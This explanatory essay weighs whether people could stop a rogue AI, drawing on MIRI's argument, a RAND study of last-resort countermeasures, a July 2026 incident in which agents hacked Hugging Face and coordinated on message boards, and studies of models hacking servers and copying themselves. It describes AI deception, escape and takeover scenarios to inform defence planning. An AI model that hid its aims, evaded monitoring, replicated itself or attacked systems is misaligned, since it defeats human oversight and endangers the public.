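A shutdown switch, a repair team or an emergency law helps only if people notice a misaligned AI while they can still stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that people would not get that chance with a sufficiently capable AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, or AI more intelligent than all humans. They want governments to halt the development of more capable general AI now, because they expect every response to come too late.

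### The argument in five premises

The argument has several steps, and a critic could accept some and reject others.

1. If developers carry on as they are, they will eventually build an AI that is better than any responder at planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. That AI will have aims that its developers did not intend, because training does not let them choose or check what a model ends up wanting.
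3. It will know that people would stop it if they learned of those aims, so it will behave well until it is confident that nobody can.
4. Once it acts, nothing people can do will be enough.
5. People will not get a second try, and their experience with weaker AIs will not have prepared them for the first.

If all five are true, money spent on responding to such an AI is wasted, and the only useful time to act is before anyone builds it.

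The third premise requires only that the AI can plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would have a 30% chance of success if it acted today and a 95% chance if it acted next year. It does better by waiting, and while it waits, responders see a well-behaved model. On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people couldn't just pull the plug, because a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the same site, adds that an AI able to kill everyone would not make the clumsy mistakes that allow a last-second rescue.

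A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains the fifth premise as a gap between "before", when people can observe a failure and learn from it, and "after", when a failure kills them. Even if AI improves gradually, people still have to apply what they learned from AIs they survived to one that might kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers learn much from the failures they survive. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven missions that later tried to land on the Moon succeeded. But when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without discovering what went wrong inside it. Chen and colleagues' agents repaired known faults quite well by such trial and error,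 but that gives little reason to expect the same repairs to work on a much more capable model.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025), a RAND paper, tests something close to the fourth premise. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It considers three measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

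**High-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires. The aim would be to destroy the computers, power supplies and communications that the AI needs. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, so even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could ruin small components. But a windowless metal-sided building weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded.

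One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover. Vermeer lists four conditions for the plan to make sense:

- The pulse disables enough equipment, which nobody can know without setting one off.
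- The United States has enough suitable warheads and ways to deliver them.
- The pulse harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to keep fighting it.
- Other nuclear powers do not take it for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the pulse had to cover the whole world.

A global internet shutdown would stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and keep existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet.

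| Method | Scale of the task | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The biggest network operators stop telling other networks how to reach them | Nearly all of these operators would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States | A capable AI might set up other routes |
| The root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, go offline | 13 servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly |
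| Crews disconnect internet exchange points and undersea cables | Over 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables | Private links and satellites would still carry traffic |

Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection of the internet impossible in any reasonable time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but even that would be a huge task. Disabling the domain name system looks easiest, but it might not stop an AI, which doesn't need names in place of numerical addresses as people do. Even a successful shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI running. People would have to find and remove them without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies also struggled to operate without it.

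Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tools that could be sent against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to adapt faster than the AI could remove them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to be strong enough to win and still obey people, but Vermeer suspects that the limits that keep it obedient could also make it lose. It might have a large advantage because it could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other measures but still calls them highly speculative. The paper gives no figures because the ideas are too undeveloped.

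Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Planning and coordination before a crisis could make other options available, such as fast local and national responses. And the lack of good tools makes preventing the crisis all the more important.

The last conclusion supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but the second counts against the claim that only prevention works. The paper also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer thinks these are probably critical parts of an overall strategy and notes that cutting power might be the better choice where authorities can identify a target. So the paper shows that a country has very poor options if it acts alone and unprepared against an AI that is already everywhere,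 but not that every response would fail.

### Where the argument fails for today's systems

The third and fourth premises were false of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents acted while people could still stop them, and OpenAI did shut its models down, though it took far too long to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because their argument is about much more capable systems. The important question for planning is how long the two premises will stay false.

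*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is a personal view by Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, who thinks it may not be long before agents fit the third premise. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. If so, today's agents didn't fit the third premise because of their goals, and developers can't count on the next agents having the same goals.

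Cotra wrote in late August that agents could probably set up a "rogue deployment" within six months, with copies that keep running inside an AI company without its permission. The copies might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As staff handed over more work, the group could gain control of the company and the development of its future models. Cotra says that what happened in July feels more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This impression deserves some weight because Cotra spent days with the evidence, but it is not a measurement. The scenario also depends on staff missing the problem at several stages, and better monitoring or a shutdown could interrupt it at any of them.

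Another reason to doubt the third premise is that an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may lose its chance to act if it waits. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that, to preserve its aims, an early misaligned AI would have to work out in secret how to align its successor with itself. If it can't, it may flee while people still have a good chance of catching it.

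In the invented example, let r be the chance that the developer replaces or catches the AI during its year of waiting. Its overall chance of success if it waits is (1 − r) × 95%, so waiting beats acting now only if

(1 − r) × 0.95 > 0.30,

which means that r has to be below about 68%. A developer that replaces its models every few months might well push r above that. But this works only if the AI minds being replaced. In July, Cotra found, agents often helped each other at the expense of their own tasks, and several ended their runs early to test something for the group. An AI that expects its successors to continue its work has little reason to hurry.

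Even if AIs eventually become unstoppable, there may be years in which they are dangerous but still beatable. One commenter under *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, estimates that three years of working with nearly human-level AIs would make a takeover about three times less likely. The main disagreement is over whether lessons from those years would carry over to superintelligence. Anyone who expects them to carry over has good reason to invest in response, while anyone who accepts the fifth premise will expect the lessons to fail when it matters.

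Good test results from weaker systems carry over badly to stronger ones, because a model waiting for a chance to misbehave would also pass. Physical limits should carry over better. A chip without power can't run any model, however intelligent, which is why Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to base defences on such limits. Responders would still have to know when to cut the power. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a strong case about an AI far more capable than its responders, but it gives no reason to neglect response to the weaker systems that exist now.

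### Early warnings and the July incident

Weaker AIs do give warnings. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists several that came to light after July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, and it blamed a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, but independent researchers did not publish the evidence until September. If someone had recognised those edits in June as the work of OpenAI's agents, the company might have had weeks to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

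Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to see warnings and dismiss them. Their example in "The Lemoine Effect," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early and others correctly dismiss it, so by the time the danger is real, people have learned to ignore that kind of alarm. OpenAI's handling of the early alerts about its agents looks similar.

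According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a good warning shot shows that an AI has impressive technical abilities and is clearly misaligned. The July incident showed both. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) used the term in *Fortune* the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and Cotra fears the incident may be the last clear warning before it is too late. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* is more sceptical and blames poor governance. OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards and kept testing after an alarm. Both readings can be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the cause was poor governance, companies can fix it with better-run tests and keep building more capable models.

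*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which supports MIRI's call for a halt, sets out conditions for a warning to change policy. Among other things, the event has to come early enough, shock people, be attributed to AI, and lead people to oppose further AI development, and a ready-made policy has to be available. The July attack on Hugging Face met the attribution condition, because OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. But it was much less of a shock to everyday life than the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which led to panic buying and queues for petrol. Few people outside the industry would have noticed the Hugging Face attack without being told.

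The events of July still had a larger effect than Yudkowsky and Soares might have predicted in 2025, when they called the reaction to earlier signs "a collective shrug". By 80,000 Hours' count, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development deliberately. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing down. A YouGov poll that month found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Of these steps, only OpenAI's pause directly held back a more capable model, and the company could end it at any time. People therefore noticed the warning, but it did not bring about the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares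 want.

### Whether preparing to respond weakens prevention

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* also warns that a scare may lead people to invest in coping with AI instead of restraining it. After a cyberattack by AI agents, for example, companies might buy more AI to defend themselves. Each purchase would make sense for the buyer, but developers would carry on as before. Similarly, a minister who has watched a successful shutdown drill may feel safer approving a more dangerous model.

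Some supporters of resilience treat it separately from slowing down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and say their strategy is not about restricting the pace of progress. Jackson presents resilience as part of competing in AI. Neither paper shows that resilience makes anyone less willing to slow down.

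If the risk of extinction is real, it matters a great deal whether preparation makes people complacent or more careful, even if the effect is tiny. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that better response tools would save a million lives on average by limiting lesser disasters. With about 8 billion people alive, those tools would do more harm than good if the confidence they created raised the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If they instead cut that chance by 1 in 8,000, they would save another million lives on average.

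Supporters of preparation can reply that response and prevention mostly use different people and budgets. A hospital that practises working without AI uses its own emergency budget and staff time, which would not otherwise go towards negotiating a treaty or studying alignment. This reply is weaker for the few experts who understand the most capable models, because response teams and prevention programmes would compete for them. Ministers and legislators also have limited time, and after passing a shutdown law they may feel that they have dealt with AI.

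The limited evidence doesn't show preparation crowding out prevention. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, and finds that society has since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that governments also failed to ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. If preparation had crowded out prevention, there should have been a lot of preparation, but by these accounts there was little of either.

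After July 2026, people pursued both defence and a slowdown. On 27 August over 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, without binding commitments. Sanders and Casar announced their bill a week later, and the two companies' chief executives backed a slowdown nine days after that. The defence pledge didn't end the pressure to slow down, though nobody can know whether the pressure would have been stronger without it. Work on responses can also increase support for prevention. In one small example, studying last resorts led Vermeer to conclude that prevention matters more.

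Response and prevention also share some tools. To enforce a halt on AI development, governments would need to know where the large clusters of chips are and be able to switch off any used to break the rules. Both abilities would help them respond to a rogue AI. A government could link the two aims more directly by forbidding developers to train a more capable model until they had shown in drills that they could shut down their current one, including a version instructed to resist. But a model that planned to resist only when it was likely to succeed might let every drill succeed, so this rule would work least well against the kind of AI that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

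## Can a response be fast enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a sufficiently capable AI would leave no time to respond. Health officials have partly answered a similar question about epidemics by timing real outbreaks.

### How quickly countries meet outbreaks

Public health researchers proposed a target called 7-1-7 in 2021. The target allows seven days to detect each suspected outbreak after it emerges, one more day to notify the authority responsible for acting on it, and another seven days for that authority to complete seven early steps. These steps include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, starting infection control and setting up coordination. For a disease that is new to the area, the first seven days begin when the first patient falls ill. The date of detection is the day anyone first records the event.

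*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) timed 41 outbreaks and similar events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,435 events in Thailand, which began applying the target nationwide in 2025.

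| Part of the target | On time in the five countries | On time in Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notify within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Complete the early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

Thailand met the targets for the three stages 85%, 73% and 83% of the time, but met all three together only half the time. If delays at each stage were unrelated, one would expect about 52%, the product of the three rates. An AI developer could likewise have good monitoring, reporting and shutdown tools and still respond late to half its incidents.

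In the five countries, officials took at least one early step within a day of notification in 80% of events, but they completed all the early steps within a week in only 49%. Bochner and colleagues found that detection was late mainly because health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification was late mainly because whoever detected the event did not tell the right authority, and the response was late mainly because money and other resources were not available at short notice. That last problem seems fairly easy to fix. Nigeria set up a fund for early investigations and cut its median response time from six days to two.

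The type of disease also mattered. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, such as Lassa fever, met the whole target, but none of the ten outbreaks of measles and other diseases with established vaccines did. This may be because people react faster to a disease that frightens them. If so, a developer should worry most about alerts that look routine, as OpenAI's did in June.

The five countries chose which events to include and assessed their own performance, so the true record may be worse. Bochner and colleagues had also not yet tested whether meeting the target reduces illness and deaths. It would be surprising if speed made no difference, but this study doesn't show how many lives responding a day sooner would save.

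### A vaccine trial that began in four days

Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, on 30 January 2025. No licensed vaccine existed for it. On 3 February researchers enrolled the first participant in a trial of a candidate vaccine. They gave the vaccine to people around known cases, a method called ring vaccination.

*Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial* (Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues, 2026) describes the days in between. The trial team called up its staff on the day of the declaration. On 31 January it ran refresher training and obtained ethical and regulatory clearance. It set up cold storage and rehearsed on 1 February, and received the vaccine from the national medical store on 2 February.

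The researchers could move this fast because they had prepared the same trial for an outbreak in 2022, which ended before they could enrol anyone. Afterwards they kept the doses in cold storage in Uganda, kept the approved protocol up to date and stayed in touch with regulators and sponsors. In 2025 they could call on up to 100 people who already knew the procedure. The institute running the trial also got permission to pay the first bills itself until the sponsors' money arrived. The remaining jobs were small by comparison, such as checking with the manufacturer that the doses had stayed cold enough.

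An AI developer could do the same after each incident. OpenAI's responders improvised a lot in July, and if the company keeps their scripts, contact lists and approvals up to date, the next team could start with those already in place.

Noticing the outbreak took longer than setting up the trial. According to *Public health round-up*, the first person identified as infected developed symptoms on 20 or 21 January, nine or ten days before the outbreak was declared. *Five Hot Topics in Tropical Medicine* counts the four days from the first case instead of the declaration, which makes the response look more than a week faster than it was. It also notes that the outbreak had only 14 cases and that the full trial results were still unpublished. The trial was organized impressively fast, but it hasn't yet shown whether the vaccine works.

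The Ugandan team also had doses to store, but planners had none when Bundibugyo virus broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. Uganda had cases too, and Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) credits health authorities who moved fast after laboratory tests confirmed the first cases in May. They had ended the outbreak by early September, before anyone had begun testing whether a purpose-built vaccine prevents the disease. Ordinary measures can sometimes be enough if people take them early.

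### Where the time went in July 2026

How OpenAI's response compares with 7-1-7 depends on which event we count from. The count could start on 12 May, when an agent posted the first request for help on an improvised message board. An internal team noticed such activity about two weeks later, but in OpenAI's account, the first sign that incident responders knew of a message board is from 27 June. A narrower count starts on 8 July, when agents reached the internet again after the repair.

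| Stage | Target for outbreaks | Counting from 12 May | Counting from 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 7 days | about 14 days | 11 days 12 hours |
| Telling the responders | 1 day | about 32 days | no delay, because the alert went straight to them |
| Understanding, deciding and starting to stop the tests | 7 days to complete the early response | 22 days | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI missed every part of the target on the longer count, but only the first part on the shorter one. The longer count may be unfair, because the May activity came from training runs, not the hacking test. But it shows that someone noticed the problem and the people responsible for acting on it did not find out, which was also the most common cause of delayed notification in the five countries.

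In June the responders understood a good deal but let the test continue, and that decision delayed the response more than any technical step did. Once OpenAI's staff decided to act, they worked quickly, except in finding every version of the research model.

Hugging Face also lost time between noticing signs of the attack and understanding them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account by an Italian IT firm, reports that several of Hugging Face's security systems raised signals during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or put them together in time. The agents took their last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. This was almost 58 hours after the agents first obtained internal data.

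According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They did this overnight between a Saturday and a Sunday. A team that only just met the 7-1-7 target would have taken 15 days. To interrupt the attack before it spread, Hugging Face would have had to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act within half a day. Ordinary security tools can work that fast, but neither company's staff were ready to use them so quickly.

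Thailand has stricter rules for its most dangerous diseases, including Ebola and plague. The law requires health workers to report them within three hours and investigate within 12. Watakulsin and colleagues found that officials met the one-day notification target for 95% of these events, compared with 73% overall, and responded on time to 99%. They detected only 71% on time, a smaller share than for other events. This fits the idea that deadlines can speed up reporting and response but not detection, although these diseases also get more attention for other reasons.

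### What delay costs

The cost of waiting depends on how fast the problem grows. If the number of copies doubles every d hours, a delay of t hours multiplies it by

2^(t/d).

People usually have some time to respond to an epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 5,794 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as of 26 August, and Xinhua reported 12,366 as of 29 November. At that rate the total doubles about every 87 days, so a week's delay makes it about 6% larger. The outbreak grew faster at first, and 6% of a large outbreak is still hundreds of people, but a response time target measured in days makes sense for a disease like this.

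A rogue AI could copy itself much more slowly or much faster than planners expect. In two invented cases, ten rogue copies of a model are running and the response comes six hours late. In the first, the AI has to open a new account for every machine it uses, and the copies double once a day, so responders face about 12 copies (10 × 2^(6/24)). In the second, the AI can start new copies automatically on machines that are already running, and the copies double every hour, so responders face 640 (10 × 2^6).

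Growth like that can't last, because a large model needs expensive chips and the AI would run out of usable machines. But it may last long enough to overwhelm the responders. Suppose they can find and remove up to 1,000 copies. Ten copies reach 1,000 after about 6.6 doublings, which gives responders 6.6 days in the slow case and 6.6 hours in the fast one. If they hire enough people to remove 10,000 copies, they gain only 3.3 more doublings, or 3.3 hours in the fast case. If they instead make copying harder, so that the number of copies doubles every two hours, they gain 6.6 hours. A limit on how many machines a new account can start in a day might therefore help more than a much larger response team.

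Neither OpenAI nor METR reported that the July agents were multiplying in this way. METR attributes the rising number of agents to OpenAI launching more sets of them on 10 and 11 July. The agents ran small programs on Hugging Face's machines, but these only carried out commands and were not copies of the model. Information, however, spread quickly among the agents. More than 50 found the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and after one of them posted a working method of attack, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Delay can therefore make an incident worse even if an AI never copies itself.

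### When to stop on uncertain evidence

Responders rarely know at first whether an alarm is real. Let p be the chance that it is, L the loss that stopping would avert if it is real, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. On average, stopping gains p × L and wastes (1 − p) × C. It is therefore worthwhile when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

L must be the loss that a stop averts when the alarm is real, minus the cost of the stop. In the example from the discussion of resilience, a $400 million shutdown averts $2 billion in losses, so C is $400 million and L is $1.6 billion. This gives the same 20% threshold as before.

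In an invented example, a developer's monitor flags a test run. Pausing the run for a day would waste $50,000 of computing and staff time if the alarm is false, but would avert $5 million of damage if the agents really are attacking something. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 50,000 / 5,050,000, or about 1%, so the staff should pause the run even if they are 95% sure that nothing is wrong. If the alarm were about a service with millions of customers, a needless stop might cost $20 million and a justified one might avert $30 million. The threshold would then be 40%, and staff who were 95% sure that nothing was wrong would be right to leave the service running while they looked for more evidence.

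The next step is to estimate p, which people often get wrong because they forget how rare real incidents are. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so an alarm has about an 8% chance of being real. That is well above the 1% threshold for pausing a test. Pausing at every alarm would waste about $50 million but avert about $450 million of damage. However, the staff would see 11 false alarms for every real one, and might well start to ignore the monitor or switch it off after a few months.

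If a short investigation would show whether the alarm is real, staff only need to decide whether to pause the run while they investigate. The same formula works, with C as the cost of the pause and L as the damage the agents could do in that time. In the example, a half-hour pause costs about $1,000. If the agents could do $20,000 of damage in half an hour, the threshold is about 5%, so with an 8% chance that the alarm is real, staff should pause first and then investigate. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff investigate first and have 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false before they are expected to pause. That wait is reasonable if little can happen in half an hour, but it is too long if the number of copies is doubling every few minutes.

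### Automatic stops and human decisions

An automatic stop acts on a threshold that people chose before the incident. On 27 June it would have replaced the judgement that the test could continue. On 19 July it could have saved more than five hours. Between 8 July and 19 July it would have made no difference, because no alert came.

Axios reports that OpenAI wants to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", while Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage at all. Judging by the July intervals, detection takes longer than shutdown, but better detection will help much less if a person then lets the run continue.

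Stock exchanges have decades of experience with automatic stops. American regulators introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The halts gave people time to think, but prices kept falling after some of them.

Much shorter pauses can also work. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. The price steadied, then began to recover. A human committee could not have made that decision in time. Two years later, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders. Its staff took about 45 minutes to stop them, and the firm lost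 more than $440 million.

Automatic halts have also gone badly. In January 2016 China introduced a rule under which a 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the rest of the day. The thresholds were so close together that many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market shut. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended it. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made some of the funds even harder to price.

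Halts seem to work best if they respond to a simple signal, cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. A share price is public and hard to misread, but there is no comparable signal for AI misbehaviour. A monitor that misses half of the simulated attacks, as Anthropic's did, would fail to trigger an automatic stop in many of the cases that matter. Exchanges also reopen automatically after 15 minutes, but restarting an AI that way would be a mistake. When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, agents were back on the internet within about a day. A person should approve every restart, even if the stop was automatic.

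A developer can use the threshold formula to decide which stops to automate. If a needless stop would do little harm, as with an internal test or a single customer's session, the threshold is so low that human judgement adds little except delay. If the stop would take a hospital's systems offline, C is large and a person should decide. The choice is harder for a large service whose copies are also spreading quickly, because a human decision might take hours and a mistaken automatic shutdown might do great harm. In that case, a developer could automate a narrower step, such as blocking all new machines and new credentials while existing work continues. Customers would hardly notice for an hour or two, which would give the people in charge time to decide whether to stop the existing work too.

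### What drills would have to measure

Nobody has published figures on how fast AI developers respond across many incidents, so the argument about speed still depends heavily on one bad month at OpenAI. Drills could supply better evidence. Bochner and colleagues note that simulation exercises can use the same measurements as real outbreaks, and a developer could adapt them by planting a harmless agent that misbehaves and recording:

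- how long it takes for anyone, or any monitor, to notice the agent;
- how long the news then takes to reach someone with authority to stop it;
- how long that person takes to decide;
- how long the staff take to halt every copy, including one whose location they do not know;
- how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, and what each needless stop costs.

Staff shouldn't know when a drill is coming, and some drills should fall on weekends. Developers would also have to agree on when each clock starts. Otherwise one company would count from the first misbehaviour and another from the first alert, as happened with the four days in Uganda.

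Researchers could estimate d by instructing a model to start new copies of itself in a closed environment and measuring how quickly it does so. If there are ten copies at the start and the team can remove 1,000, the whole response has to fit within 6.6 × d. If d is a day, most developers could probably respond in time with better reporting and a firm rule about pausing. If d is an hour, they would need automatic stops, and people would mainly decide when to restart.

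A few successful drills would not prove much. A team that fails one drill in ten still has about a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row (0.9^30), so a developer needs dozens of drills before it can claim to be reliable, and it has to repeat them as its models change. The slowest response times matter more than the average, because one late response may allow most of the damage.

Noticing will be the hardest stage to measure accurately. A planted agent that misbehaves openly tests whether people read their alerts, but not whether they would catch a model that is trying to hide. To test that, a developer can instruct the agent to hide as well as it can. If staff take longer to find it after each model upgrade, that would be a strong reason to side with Yudkowsky and Soares. If detection times held steady or fell, that would be weaker evidence for the other side, since a model with aims of its own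 might hide better than one following instructions.

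## Can a runaway AI still be reached and shut off?

A fast response only helps if responders can reach the computers the AI runs on. As long as every copy runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can cut the power. Once copies run elsewhere, responders have to work through whoever supplies what those copies need.

### What a copy needs to keep running

To keep running, a copy of a runaway AI needs the weights, chips with enough memory to hold them, money to rent the chips or a way to hijack them, and access that lasts after somebody notices. Responders only have to take away one of these, so they should look for the one hardest to replace.

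A model's size determines how many chips it needs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes (GB), or roughly one byte for each of its 122 billion parameters. An H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs two, which leaves about 41 GB for the text it is working on. Renting both costs $5–8 an hour, or $44,000–70,000 a year.

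The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters. Some of the best closed models may have more than 5 trillion, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The table applies the same arithmetic and price per chip to models of those sizes, assuming that H100s come in servers of eight.

| Parameters | Size of the weights | H100s needed | Rent per year |
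|---|---|---|---|
| 122 billion | 119 GB | 2 | $44,000–70,000 |
| 1 trillion | about 1,000 GB | 13, so two servers | $350,000–560,000 |
| 5 trillion | about 5,000 GB | 63, so eight servers | $1.4–2.2 million |

The smallest of these would have to earn about the US federal minimum wage, $7.25 an hour, around the clock to rent the hardware it runs on. That seems a low barrier for a model that can write software, although it would have to find customers and collect payment without revealing what it is. A stolen copy of the largest would need 64 chips working together, which far fewer places can supply.

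A much smaller model can run without data-centre chips. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, it would take nearly half an hour to write a 500-word page.

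Kimwolf, a criminal network of hijacked household devices, had over 2 million at its peak. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, relays an estimate that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of an AI, with the combined output of about 40 H100s. At the speed measured on the TV boxes, the output would be closer to that of 26. An AI spread across millions of household devices would therefore be extremely hard to remove, but it would have less computing power than a modest company can rent.

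### Whether models can copy themselves

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, which could earn money through scams and hide in many small clusters of chips. The next step was to measure whether models had the skills to do this.

RepliBench, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, covers four kinds of task: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it, and staying there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

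AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows rapid improvement on 11 of these tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate itself.

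These scores overstate what a model could have done in practice, because a real copy has to complete every stage in a row without anyone noticing. If each of four stages independently had a 60% chance of success, a model would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6^4).

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the stages in one test in May 2026. They told models to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The Claude and OpenAI models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with only 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 33% of attempts, on a single chip.

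The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all its runs. But refusals are a poor safeguard in open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction and then left it alone. It copied itself through a chain of three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The four machines were on three continents, so a shutdown order in any one country would have missed some of the copies.

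The test was easy in several ways. Each server had a single simple weakness and no defences, and stored login details where real servers rarely keep them. The researchers also told the models which server to attack. They think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. Their results show that copying a model is no longer much of an obstacle once an agent is inside a suitable machine, but give little evidence of how many such machines it would find.

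In October, Zhou and Freeman tested a different kind of target, an isolated network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, put a working AI on all eight in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

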